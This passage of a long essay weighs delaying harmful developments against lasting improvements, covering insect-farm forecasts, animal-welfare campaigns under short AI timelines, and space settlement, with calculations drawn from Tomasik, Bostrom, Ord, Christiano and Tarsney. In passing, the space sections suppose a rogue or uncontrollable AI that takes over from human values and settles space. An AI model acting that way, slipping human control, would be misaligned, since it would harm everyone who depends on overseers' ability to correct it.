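| Actual | 15,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes | 7,500 tonnes |

The delay averts more than three times as much harm as the improvement under Rabobank's growth forecast, but less harm than the improvement under the slower growth that actually occurred. The slower growth reduces the delay's value by 94% and the improvement's by 68%. The improvement loses less because it also helps the insects that the industry was already farming.

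The figures for actual output are rough. The 15,000 tonnes are a company's estimate of dried meal, and the higher estimates for 2021 may include whole insects, which weigh more. If output in 2026 were above about 19,000 tonnes, the delay would again be worth more than the improvement. But even at 30,000 tonnes, the delay would avert only 20,000 tonnes' worth of harm, about a quarter of what Rabobank's forecast implied. Campaigners who had won the moratorium and used that forecast as their baseline would have claimed far too much credit, since most of the growth they thought they had postponed would not have happened by 2026 anyway.

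The forecasts for insect farming perhaps deserved suspicion, because companies looking for investment have a reason to predict rapid growth. The same caution applies to JBS's plans in Nigeria. Forecasts of African chicken farming have a firmer basis, since they extrapolate from population, income and what happened in other countries, whereas forecasters of insect farming had no earlier boom to learn from.

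### Opposing insect farms, and moving them

Bollard suggested in 2021 that advocates oppose new regulatory approvals for insect farming, because blocking deregulation is easier than winning new rules. Thirteen animal groups had already objected to a European proposal to let farmers feed insects to chickens and pigs. He also suggested opposing investment by governments and socially motivated investors. He is usually skeptical of campaigns against investment because other investors can step in, but he thought few would offer insect companies equally generous terms. In France, ONEI, a group critical of insect farming, has since worked with the Insect Institute on research questioning the industry's environmental and economic claims.

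Critics and regulators may have slowed the insect industry somewhat, but high production costs probably slowed it more. *Insect protein* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) lists these costs along with weak demand, consumer disgust and restrictions on feed. If the companies would have failed anyway, a campaign against them did little to delay the industry's growth.

The feed restrictions also moved some farms abroad. European rules prevent insect farmers from using most animal by-products or consumer food waste, so they buy more expensive feed. Protix gives this as one reason for shifting its expansion to Southeast Asia, where energy, labor and buildings are also cheaper. The French firm nextProtein is completing a second plant in Tunisia, with a capacity of 2,500 tonnes of meal a year. Adhiambo and Stumpe say that investors are increasingly looking at Africa and other poorer regions. If Protix builds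 a plant in Asia as large as the one it abandoned in Poland, it will farm just as many insects as it would have in Poland, though a European campaigner might count the abandoned plant as a success.

### Whether insects suffer, and what would help them

Nobody knows whether insects can suffer. Bollard cites an experiment in which researchers subjected flies to punishment they could not escape. The flies developed something resembling depression, and lithium, which treats depression in people, relieved it. He sees this as a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that insects feel nothing, but not as proof that they suffer. Even a small chance that they do is important because farms can hold so many of them. Bollard says a single new Canadian cricket farm could hold 20 to 29 billion insects at once, roughly as many as all the vertebrate land animals on the world's farms.

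The chance that insects are sentient doesn't affect whether delay or improvement is better. If the chance is 20%, both have one-fifth of the expected value they would have if insects were certainly sentient. The comparison does depend on how bad the insects' lives on farms are. Crowded, damp and dark conditions that would distress a chicken may suit a fly larva. If the larvae live tolerably and suffer only when workers kill them, a delay averts less suffering than one would expect from the number of insects, and a quicker method of slaughter could prevent most of their suffering. Quicker slaughter would prevent little of it if their whole lives are miserable.

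When Bollard wrote, little was known about welfare standards either. One of the few mentions of welfare on Ÿnsect's website was a claim that killing insects in hot water vapor was quick and free of stress, but the American Veterinary Medical Association had concluded that boiling was not a humane way to kill invertebrates. A regulator could have required another method while the large factories were still being planned. But nobody could have said with confidence how much suffering that would prevent, whereas a delay at least does not require knowing which conditions insects mind.

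### Standards set before the farms are built

A standard is cheapest to meet before construction. Converting existing barns is expensive, but a farmer who has not yet built can choose a cage-free barn and pay only the difference in cost between the two systems. Switching to cages later would require another large investment, so an early standard may last longer than a later one. This matters a great deal for the African campaigns because most of their benefit is decades away.

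Regulators may also set a standard for an industry that never develops. In 2021 the world's largest insect farming company, Ÿnsect, raised mealworms, but most of the large producers still operating raise black soldier flies. The head of Protix compares the difference between the two insects to that between chickens and pigs. Detailed rules written in 2021 for keeping mealworms would now cover few farms, although a general requirement to test slaughter methods could have applied to both species.

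Early standards could also last because they protect producers from imports that don't meet them. Europe's feed rules for farmed insects suggest this, although they are not about welfare. Agronutris, a French insect producer, complains that the rules raise its costs, but values the protection because imported insect products have to meet the same standards. Its support is limited, since it still wants regulators to allow more kinds of feed. If an African government applied a cage ban to imported eggs as well as domestic ones, farmers who had built cage-free barns would have a similar reason to defend the ban.

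## The same choice when the end may be near: animal campaigns and short AI timelines

Che expects most of the benefit from African cage bans to come decades from now. Some animal advocates doubt that farms will still exist by then, or that today's laws will still apply to them, because they expect advanced AI to transform the economy within a decade or two. If they are right, farming will end soon, and delaying a barn in Poland would not change the date.

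A commenter on Šimčikas's Polish estimate noted that delaying meat production prevents much suffering only if production will someday start to fall. Advanced AI might cause that decline.

### Which campaigns are fast enough

In *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a website for people trying to do as much good as they can), Hazo asks how soon each kind of campaign could help an animal if everything went well. Hazo is responding to a review that advised advocates to discount later benefits heavily.

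The fastest reforms add equipment to existing buildings or boats. A slaughterhouse can install a machine that stuns chickens with gas, a hatchery can install one that identifies male chicks before they hatch, and a fishing boat can carry a stunner. Animals benefit as soon as the machine is running, and one hatchery or slaughterhouse serves many farms. Dealing directly with whoever will use the machine also helps. The Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity, gives stunners to shrimp producers, whereas a supermarket that makes a pledge still has to get its suppliers to change.

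Persuading people to eat less meat works more slowly, because many of the animals are already on farms. American farmers raise beef cattle for 18 to 22 months, so a fall in demand may not help any cattle until that much time has passed. Chickens raised for meat live only four to six weeks, but they come from several generations of breeding flocks, which breeders would not shrink immediately.

Cage-free barns take months or years to build or convert. Hazo suspects the campaigns that change the most are also the slowest. If egg producers expected a pledge, they may have already started building, in which case the campaign made little difference. If the pledge surprises them, the hens have to wait for new barns. Slower-growing breeds of chicken may take longer still, since breeders have to raise three earlier generations before the first extra chickens hatch. Laws usually phase in over several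 years. Cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, is among the approaches least likely to help in time, because nobody was producing it on an industrial scale when the post appeared.

In the comments, someone who works on corporate pledges argued that some of these times are too long. Breeders already have parent stock for slower-growing chickens and could expand in a year or two. A barn whose hens are near the end of their laying lives can convert about as quickly as a slaughterhouse can install a stunning machine. The campaigner also pointed out that a better breed does much more for a chicken than a better slaughter method, so a ranking by speed alone could mislead.

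For shrimp, however, the fast option may also have a large effect. Šimčikas estimates that the Shrimp Welfare Project's stunners avert the equivalent of 25,000 days of disabling chicken pain per dollar, more than fifty times the average for the Polish programs. That estimate gives severe pain a great deal of weight. On the scale that gives it less, another charity's shrimp-stunning work averts an estimated 481 suffering-adjusted days per dollar, slightly below the 540 for Polish cage-free pledges.

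### Whether a near end makes delay more valuable

A commenter on Hazo's post named Ben added that delaying tactics might be relatively more valuable if farming will soon be irrelevant. If that happens in ten years and a farm takes five years to build, delaying construction by five years is equivalent to preventing the farm altogether. Ben credited the point to Jakub Stencel of Anima International, the charity that runs Stop the Farms.

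Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the delay removes five years of the farm's operation whether farming ends in year 10 or year 20. In the first case, the farm never operates instead of operating for five years. In the second, it operates for ten years instead of fifteen. Ben answered that earlier years count for more if one discounts the future, but the commenter pointed out that the farm is missing in years 6 to 10 in both cases. A given discount rate assigns those years the same value whenever farming ends.

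Ben then compared two campaigns. One spares five animals a year for ten years, and the other spares four a year for as long as farming lasts. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Campaign | Farming ends in 10 years | Farming ends in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five animals a year for ten years | 50 | 50 |
| Four animals a year until farming ends | 40 | 80 |

Both commenters were right. The ten-year campaign spares 50 animals whether farming ends in ten years or twenty, so a near end makes it no more valuable in absolute terms. But the lasting campaign loses half its value if farming ends in ten years instead of twenty, which makes the ten-year campaign the better choice. The lasting campaign is better if farming continues for more than 12.5 years.

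A donor dividing a fixed budget between these two campaigns needs to know only which is better, so a nearer end is a reason to move money to the delay campaign. It is not a reason to move money there from something unrelated, such as malaria nets, unless the nets also lose value.

The reversal would not appear at a high discount rate. In an earlier illustration, Ben valued each year 20% less than the year before. At that rate, the lasting campaign would remain behind even if farming never ended. If farming ends in year 20, the lasting campaign is ahead only at discount rates below about 13%.

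The critic eventually accepted Ben's point but added that a near end favors whatever takes effect soon, not delay in particular. A campaign that delayed a farm for a very long time would lose most of its value if the end were near.

### Three campaigns and four end dates

An invented example makes it possible to compare campaigns that start at different times. A campaigner can pay for one of three things:

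- Stunning machines that start working after one year and avert the equivalent of 30,000 bird-years of harm every year.
- Protests against a planned barn for 100,000 chickens, which would otherwise open in five years and now opens in ten.
- A cage law that takes effect in five years and reduces the suffering of 300,000 hens by a fifth, which averts 60,000 bird-years of harm every year.

| Farming ends in | Stunning machines | Five-year delay | Cage law |
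|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 120,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 years | 270,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| 20 years | 570,000 | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| 40 years | 1,170,000 | 500,000 | 2,100,000 |

The machines avert the most harm if farming ends within 6.7 years, the delay does if it ends between 6.7 and 13.3 years from now, and the law does if it lasts longer. As the critic expected, a long delay is like the law in that it averts more harm the longer farming lasts. Keeping the same barn from opening for thirty years would avert 3 million bird-years if farming lasted forty years, but only 500,000 if it lasted ten.

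Current forecasts of advanced AI are not enough to determine which row applies. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives this century. These dates fall both before and after 2040, when the law would overtake the delay, and farming might continue for many years after AGI arrives.

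Šimčikas's figures for Poland also depend on the end date. The estimate for cage-free pledges includes a 1.5% chance each year that something will make them irrelevant, and a commenter suggested raising that chance to represent short AI timelines. At 10% a year, the thirty or so years by which the pledges precede a European ban count as only about nine, and the pledges' score falls from 540 suffering-adjusted days per dollar to about 200. Stop the Farms scored 293, well below the pledges, after an allowance for existing farms raising more birds. If the blocked farms would have opened in three years, a 10% yearly risk reduces that score to about 214, roughly level with the pledges.

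### Delays that come too late or do not last

In the first row of the table, the delay averts nothing because farming ends before the barn would have opened. The builders might also expect farming to end. Ben's critic doubted that farmers would build a farm if they expected farming to be irrelevant by the time they finished. If the investors would have cancelled the barn anyway, a campaign against it averts no harm.

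Other producers can also shorten the benefit of a delay. When protests postpone a Polish farm instead of blocking it, the farm opens about two years late on average, but Šimčikas guesses that the benefit lasts only 0.6 years. If the benefit of the five-year delay in the example shrank in the same proportion, it would last a year and a half, and the delay would avert 150,000 bird-years. The stunning machines would then be better than the delay no matter when farming ended.

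The critic also doubted that reducing animal farming is good. On this view, farmland affects soil nematodes, mites and springtails so much that more farming improves animal welfare overall, even if the farmed animals have bad lives. Anyone who accepts this should oppose delays, but could still support welfare standards that leave the amount of farmland unchanged.

### If AI does not end animal farming

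The case for delay also weakens if AI leaves the farms open. In *Toward animal-inclusive AI*, Bollard (2023) described optimists' hope that AI would soon help develop cheaper and tastier alternatives to animal products. But in a later interview, *Lewis Bollard on the 7 most promising ways to end factory farming*, he said that what animals' bodies can withstand now limits factory farming, and raised the possibility that AI might find ways to push the animals further while keeping them alive.

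*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, another forum post, puts the chance that transformative AI ends factory farming at 32%, assuming humans still exist. It gives cultivated meat an 80% chance of being developed and, if that happens, only a 40% chance that most of the meat people eat will be cultivated or otherwise made without living animals. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had put the second figure at 70%, which would make the overall chance 56%.

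The lower figure is based on an argument about prices. Robots and a better understanding of biology would reduce the cost of cultivated meat, but also of barns, equipment and animal breeding. Feed crops would then be the main cost of both cultivated and conventional meat. Cultivated beef might become cheaper than conventional beef, but shrimp turn feed into flesh so efficiently that cultivated shrimp might never be cheaper than farmed shrimp. If a year's supply of either kind of meat cost a rich person about ten dollars, most people would buy whichever they preferred, and only 13% of consumers today say they would prefer cultivated meat.

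A commenter replied that producers may matter more than consumers, because cultivated meat could spare them disease outbreaks, antibiotics and slaughterhouses. This is a fair objection, but it holds only if AI doesn't solve the same problems on ordinary farms.

If AI either ends farming in year 10 or leaves it unchanged until year 40, the better choice depends on the chance of the early end. At 32%, the cage law in the example averts about 1.5 million bird-years in expectation, three times as much as the delay. At 56%, it still averts more than twice as much. The delay is better only if the chance exceeds 89%. A commenter on Hazo's post similarly argued that even a 30% chance of an AI disaster soon leaves a 70% chance that slower animal campaigns produce benefits.

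Some people are above 89%. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* said many effective altruists outside animal welfare are about 99% sure that transformative AI will end factory farming, while most animal advocates see an unacceptable risk that it won't. Part of the disagreement is about who will be left to eat meat. A commenter from AI safety said the people they talk to mostly expect the remaining humans to be a marginal group, like the Amish today.

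If AI makes farming larger, the law would avert even more bird-years, provided it covers the new barns. If the number of hens doubled after year 10, the law would avert 1.5 million bird-years by year 20 instead of 900,000, while the delay of one barn would still avert 500,000. Delaying the growth of the whole industry would also avert more, because each year of delay would hold back more barns.

AI could also improve conditions on farms. The same post argues that if people become very rich, decent conditions will cost them almost nothing, although it notes that farmers already neglect some cheap improvements. If every farm would meet the new standard from year 10 even without the law, the law would avert only 300,000 bird-years, the same as if farming ended then. The delay would still avert 500,000, all between years 5 and 10, so it could be the better choice even if farming never ended.

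### Whether today's standards would carry over

The cage law's column also assumes that the law stops mattering when farming as it now exists ends. Advocates could plan on that basis, giving almost no weight to anything a campaign achieves after transformative AI arrives. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* describes this as a less ambitious but plausible strategy. It warns that advocates still couldn't carry on as usual, because many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference.

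The law would be worth more if its standard survived the transformation. If farming as it now exists ends in year 10, the law is worth 200,000 bird-years less than the delay. A 10% chance that the law keeps protecting the same number of hens for another 34 years would make up the difference.

*The future will be weirder than that* argues against expecting such survival. It disputes the prediction that farm lobbies will go on winning bans on cultivated meat after AGI arrives. It says there is no obvious way for the politics of 2026 to have any force by then, and that even describing a world after AGI in which current law still applies is an unsolved problem.

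But AI might also preserve things as they are. In the interview, Bollard worries that it could lock in current moral values, though he says he understands this possibility less well. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* notes that some American ports have to pay dock workers whose jobs machines have taken over, and imagines similar rules persisting after advanced AI arrives. Such rules could protect cages as easily as ban them. The commenter considers preventing harmful lock-in one of the few promising ways to influence the world after the transition to advanced AI.

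## Space settlement: what a postponement is worth by itself

Blocking a farm or passing a cage law can matter for some decades. If people or machines from Earth settle other planets, what they do there could continue for billions of years. Settlement also hasn't begun, so a delay adds no harm in the meantime. But many people who write about settlement expect it to do good, and anyone who wants to postpone it has to explain why that expectation is wrong.

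### Why settlement might add to suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a chance of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate leaves out happiness, which Tomasik thinks settlement would plausibly also increase, so someone can accept it and still hope that settlement goes ahead.

Part of the suffering would come from wild animals. Settlers might make other planets habitable for animals from Earth (terraforming) or send out small capsules to start life on more distant ones. Many wild animals die in pain soon after birth, so spreading nature would spread suffering. Tomasik doubts that terraforming matters much in the long run, because it would take thousands of years. He expects human-level digital minds within a few hundred years at most, and they don't need a habitable planet.

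Computers could hold far more minds than planets could, because living things capture only a tiny fraction of their star's energy. A civilization that captured more might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets, perhaps to predict what kinds of aliens it might meet, and the simulated animals might suffer as real ones do. It might also rely for routine work on what Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines", learning algorithms that resemble the pain systems in animal brains closely enough to suffer.

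Conflict could add to the harm. Rival AI systems might plan for war by simulating huge numbers of battles in fine detail, perhaps with fighters who can suffer. Competition might also replace human values with whatever helps settlers expand fastest.

Settlement could reduce suffering if other planets have animals that need help, an idea the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions". Tomasik points out that nobody has found such animals, that most alien life would probably resemble bacteria or plants, and that environmentalists might want settlers to leave it alone. Even if every reachable planet had suffering animals and the settlers meant to help them, he would still expect total suffering to rise, because the settlers would use the stars' energy to run many more minds.

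Staying at home would also prevent less suffering if aliens settled the same region later. Suppose that settlement guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens. Settling first then causes less expected suffering if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But if there is an even chance that a rogue AI or blind competition takes over from human values and does as much harm as the aliens would, the expected harm of settling rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the aliens', and the threshold rises to 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come, but he still gives calculations like these as a main reason for being unsure whether settlement is bad.

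### A case for staying on Earth for centuries

The political scientist Daniel Deudney also wants people to hold back, but his main fear is for humanity. In a 2020 book, he argues that expansion into space is an existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Supporters of settlement usually claim the opposite, since a disaster on one planet would spare people on others. Deudney replies that expansion creates new ways to destroy a planet. Nuclear weapons are one danger, and a power that can steer asteroids is perhaps a greater one, because it could aim one at Earth.

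He thinks that near-term settlement would almost certainly end in catastrophic conflict. A distant colony might also build a dangerous AI that nobody on Earth could stop. He advises humanity to stay on Earth for at least the next few centuries and possibly forever.

Deudney says too little about how governments would enforce a postponement. Keeping everyone on Earth for centuries would take a great deal of coercion, and an authority strong enough to do it could itself be dangerous. He also pays little attention to digital minds, which are central to Tomasik's worry.

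In his argument, a delay has a different kind of value. If settlers would go to war no matter when they left, leaving three centuries later would postpone the war by three centuries. The delay would make war less likely only if people used the time to become better at controlling their weapons, so most of the value he sees in restraint comes from that improvement.

### Whether the future would be good on balance

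In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for the hopeful view. They first ask what would happen if today's civilization spread through space, and find no clear answer. They judge that the average human life is worth living, the average life on a factory farm probably isn't, and the lives of wild animals may be bad on average. Wild vertebrates outnumber people by about 10,000 to one, and insects and spiders do so by at least 100 million to one.

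The total therefore depends on how much a small animal counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model in which the future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts as a millionth of a person on the first rule and a thousandth on the second. The second rule gives so much weight to small wild animals that their suffering outweighs the happiness of people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in some of the model's other assumptions, and changing those could reverse the result again.

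Their main argument is that future agents will probably value some things that people today would also value on reflection, and other things that people today are indifferent to. These agents are very unlikely to value exactly what people today consider bad. If they are powerful enough to get what they want, the future should contain more good than bad.

This argument is stronger against deliberate cruelty than against harm as a by-product. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves give the example of factory farming, which people developed to get meat, not to hurt animals. Suffering subroutines would be another example.

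They also argue that if humanity died out, aliens, another species from Earth or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead, perhaps with worse results. They accept that settlement could still look bad to someone who thinks preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, even if the future had far more happiness relative to suffering than the present.

A critic of their argument, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it is reasonable to hold that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for the most severe suffering. On this view, a future in which most people are happy could still be bad overall. In one imaginary world, everyone flourishes and nobody suffers. In another, a vast number of people live in constant agony, and a far larger number have lives that are barely worth living. If happiness can always make up for suffering, the second world is better than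 the first, provided it contains enough of the barely worthwhile lives. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and the critic thinks it is reasonable to reject it.

The critic accepts that Brauner and Grosse-Holz are probably right for someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, but is less optimistic about moral progress. Factory farming would have proved badly wrong anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering people cause. Artificial minds will probably be even harder to sympathize with than chickens.

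People disagree about whether space settlement would be good or bad, and calculations about its timing can't resolve that disagreement. The comparison below assumes that settlement would do net harm in expectation. Readers who expect net good can treat each benefit of delay as a loss of the same size.

Delay is also worth less because settlement might not increase suffering. On Tomasik's figures, there is a 30% chance that it would not. If settlement would reduce suffering in those cases by as much as it would increase it in the others, the expected value of a delay is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times what it would be if the harm were certain. Making settlers treat other minds better is useful whether settlement increases or reduces suffering overall.

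### Bostrom's exchange rate between years and risk

In his 2003 argument about delayed settlement, Nick Bostrom assumes that settled worlds would be full of worthwhile lives. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. Each could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is enough for 10³⁸ minds at once, so every century of waiting would lose about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ lives a second. If there were no simulated minds and ten billion people lived around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

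These numbers appear to make speed more important than anything else, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. If settled worlds last a billion years at a steady level, one percentage point more chance of reaching that future is worth

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

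of it. Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

He makes an exception for people who care only about those already alive or certain to be born. They have some reason to hurry, because rapid progress in medicine might let people alive today survive long enough to benefit from settlement.

For someone who expects harm, delaying settlement by one second prevents 10²⁹ bad lives. But by the same exchange rate as before, making settlement 1% less harmful for its whole duration would prevent as much harm as delaying it by 10 million years.

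Bostrom's own priority is harder to reverse. If settlement is bad, preventing human extinction might seem bad too, because it makes settlement more likely. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz thinks settlement may well be bad but strongly opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely. Such an attempt would discredit the effort to reduce suffering and betray people with other values. It could also cause a catastrophe that humanity survives in a worse state, and the moral view behind it might be mistaken. The critic recommends looking for ways to improve the long-term future that people with different moral views can support.

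### How fast galaxies move out of reach

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is based on the lifespan of galaxies. A delay also reduces the number of galaxies that settlers can ever reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies in its Local Group, but galaxies outside the group keep getting farther away. Beyond a certain distance, even light that leaves the Milky Way now will never reach them.

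In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) puts the limit of reachable space at 16.5 billion light years, measured by today's distances between galaxies. The sphere inside this limit contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by one light year per year. Because volume scales with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives the loss as roughly one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. People can't change when a galaxy leaves the sphere, so each galaxy has a fixed deadline for setting out to settle it.

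| Share of reachable galaxies lost | Length of the delay |
|---|---|
| one part in 5 billion | one year |
| 0.02% | a million years |
| 0.2% | ten million years |
| 2% | a hundred million years |
| 20% | a billion years |
| 80% | ten billion years |
| all but the Local Group | about 150 billion years |

If every galaxy would suffer equal harm, the left-hand column also shows the size of the lasting improvement that would avert as much harm as the delay. Ord makes the same comparison for people who hope for settlement, and finds that a year's wait is worthwhile for them if it makes spacecraft faster, a successful launch more likely or the resulting civilization better by one part in 5 billion.

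In an online discussion about whether to speed up AI, one commenter put the yearly loss at one part in 10 billion, half of Ord's figure. The delay that equals a permanent 1% improvement is 1% divided by the yearly loss:

- At one part in 10 billion a year: 0.01 × 10,000,000,000 = 100 million years.
- At Ord's one part in 5 billion a year: 0.01 × 5,000,000,000 = 50 million years.

Nobody could delay settlement for anything like that long, so the choice between the two figures makes no practical difference. Using Ord's figure, a century's delay would avert one part in 50 million of the harm, the same expected amount as a campaign with a one in 500,000 chance of achieving a permanent 1% improvement. Both figures for the improvement depend on it lasting as long as settlement does, which is a demanding assumption about anything people do now.

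Settlers would also reach each galaxy a year later, but this adds very little to the loss. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so arriving a year late removes less than one part in a trillion of the time available.

If settlers spread in all directions, so that settlement grows with the cube of time, a 1% improvement averts more harm than a one-year delay only after about 400 years. By then, settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have traveled just 40 light years. Someone who cares only about the first few centuries of settlement should therefore prefer the delay. Over the whole future, however, the improvement averts 50 million times as much harm as the delay.

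Slower spacecraft hardly change the percentages, but they greatly reduce the number of galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million, and a year's delay would put 0.003 galaxies out of reach instead of three.

Even a tiny share of such a future can be enormous. Three galaxies a year amounts to thousands of stars every second, and if settlement would fill them with suffering, a year's delay could avert more suffering than all the farm reforms in the world. Because the percentage is small, improving settlement is better than delaying it, provided that people can improve it, but a delay may still be worth more than a campaign on another issue, such as chicken welfare.

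This assumes that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord warns that this isn't settled and that some evidence casts doubt on the model. If the expansion stopped accelerating, galaxies would probably stay within reach for longer, so a delay would lose fewer of them.

### If progress levels off

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different reason for thinking that the timing of progress matters little. He argues that progress must eventually come close to its limits, and that if civilization lasts long after that, distant descendants will live about equally well whether their ancestors progressed quickly or slowly. Faster progress is still very good for the next few generations, because better technology improves people's lives and leads to still better technology.

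Christiano says that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much better to live in, but after that all the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He thinks it matters far more whether people's ability to solve problems grows faster than their ability to create new ones.

A commenter objected that some threats, such as an asteroid or visitors from another civilization, arrive on a date that doesn't depend on human progress, so humanity is more likely to survive them if it is more advanced by then. Christiano put the combined chance of such events at less than 0.01% a year. The commenter replied that even 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years, which is too much to ignore if progress continues for that long. An event like this would end a harmful settlement on a date that a delay doesn't change, so the chance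 of one adds to the value of a delay.

In a comment on his 2024 paper, Ord answered that a plateau doesn't make the timing of progress unimportant in absolute terms. Advancing progress by a year adds one year at the level civilization finally reaches, which is worth a great deal if civilization has spread to billions of billions of worlds by then. But it adds only one year however long the plateau lasts, whereas reducing existential risk becomes more valuable the longer the plateau lasts. Ord therefore sees a plateau as a reason to think that reducing existential risk, or making some other lasting change, matters even more than progress.

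The same reply applies to a harmful settlement. A one-year delay averts one year of harm at the final rate. If harm continues at that rate for a billion years, until an outside event ends it, a lasting 1% improvement averts 10 million times as much harm as the delay. Christiano is right that the delay averts only a small part of the total harm, but that amount is still very large, as Ord says.

Ord doesn't think that a plateau is certain, mainly because humanity might not survive long enough to reach one.

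### Tomasik's advice: make settlement more humane

Tomasik advises people not to fight space settlement, even if they share his expectation that it will add to suffering. He argues that someone will probably continue to develop the technology and that stopping everyone would take extreme measures. The people who continue will eventually hold most of the world's power, and they will tend to be those who most want settlement.

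He does think there is a small chance that opponents could prevent settlement altogether. That chance is worth far more than any postponement they might achieve. If they had one chance in a thousand of preventing it permanently, their campaign would avert 0.1% of the harm in expectation, while a certain delay of a century would avert only one part in 50 million. But Tomasik thinks they can do better by making a deal. They would let others settle space, and the settlers would in return take more precautions against suffering. A 10% chance of reducing the suffering by a tenth would avert 1% of it, or ten times as much as the attempt at prevention. (All these odds are invented.)

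A deal would also be useful if Tomasik is wrong about settlement. In the 30% of cases where settlement wouldn't add to suffering, successful opponents would have stopped something that might have reduced it, whereas precautions against cruelty would still do good.

Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other in any single round, but both do better if they cooperate throughout. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of this game, the most successful strategies never betrayed the other player first. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should start by cooperating with supporters of settlement, stop only if the supporters ignore their concerns, and resume once the supporters start to listen.

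Suppose one donor plans to give a million dollars to promote settlement and another plans to give a million to oppose it. If the two campaigns would cancel out, both donors would do better to give the money to a project they both value, such as research on how to recognize suffering in artificial minds.

Tomasik also worries that people who openly fight settlement could damage the reputation of the cause of reducing suffering, as a few violent activists have done to the whole animal movement. Almost everyone already cares about preventing suffering, and he doesn't want them to associate that aim with a group they despise. Supporters of settlement are also more likely to listen to allies when they decide whether to spread wild animals or run simulations that might contain suffering.

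The plan's weak point is that the opponents have little to offer. If they almost certainly can't stop settlement, its supporters lose nothing by refusing a deal. Tomasik's best answer is that many of the concessions would require little sacrifice. Few people are strongly attached to the idea of filling other planets with wild animals, and if engineers could make an algorithm do the same work without suffering, most people would probably want them to. The deal is most likely to fail where preventing suffering would require a large sacrifice, for example if the algorithms that suffer are also the most efficient ones.

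## Space settlement: whether an improvement lasts, and whether waiting produces one

A 1% improvement to a harmful settlement would avert about 50 million times as much harm as a year's delay, but only if the improvement lasted as long as the settlement. If settlers dropped it after a few million years, nearly all of the harm would still follow, because the settlement would do most of its harm much later, when it was far larger. By comparison, the oldest known written laws are about four thousand years old.

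### How quickly an effect can fade and still matter

Longtermism is the view that what people should do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) uses a model to test this view against the objection that nobody can predict those effects. It compares two ways for a donor to spend $1 million. The donor can pay for public health in poor countries, which adds about 10,000 years of healthy life, or can slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and then settles other stars.

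Settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed, so the number of stars they hold grows roughly with the cube of time. Meanwhile, unforeseen events can cancel the donor's effect. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization that the donor helped to save. Or it might turn out that another intelligent species would have filled humanity's place, in which case the donor's help stops mattering once that species would have arrived. Tarsney gives these "exogenous nullifying events" a constant yearly rate r. The expected value of the donor's money is then

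p · ∫ [v_E + v_S · n(t)] · e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, v_E is the value of a year of life on Earth, v_S is the value of a year at one settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. The last factor is the chance that no nullifying event has happened yet. It has the same form as the decay curve for a fading improvement, with a mean lifetime of 1/r.

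Tarsney chooses most of his figures to make things hard for longtermism:

- **Effect of the money:** p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work.
- **Value:** 6 billion healthy years of life per year on Earth and 300 million at each settled star.
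- **Speed:** a tenth of the speed of light.
- **Stars:** as dense as in the Milky Way out to 130,000 light years, and about 7,600 times sparser beyond that.
- **End date:** 10¹⁴ years from now, when the last stars burn out.

He doesn't settle on a value for r, which he considers the most important figure and the hardest to estimate. The table gives the value of trying to prevent extinction as a multiple of the value of the health program.

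| Nullifying events | Mean lifetime of the effect | Value if people settle the stars | Value if they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million a year | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million a year | 100 million years | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

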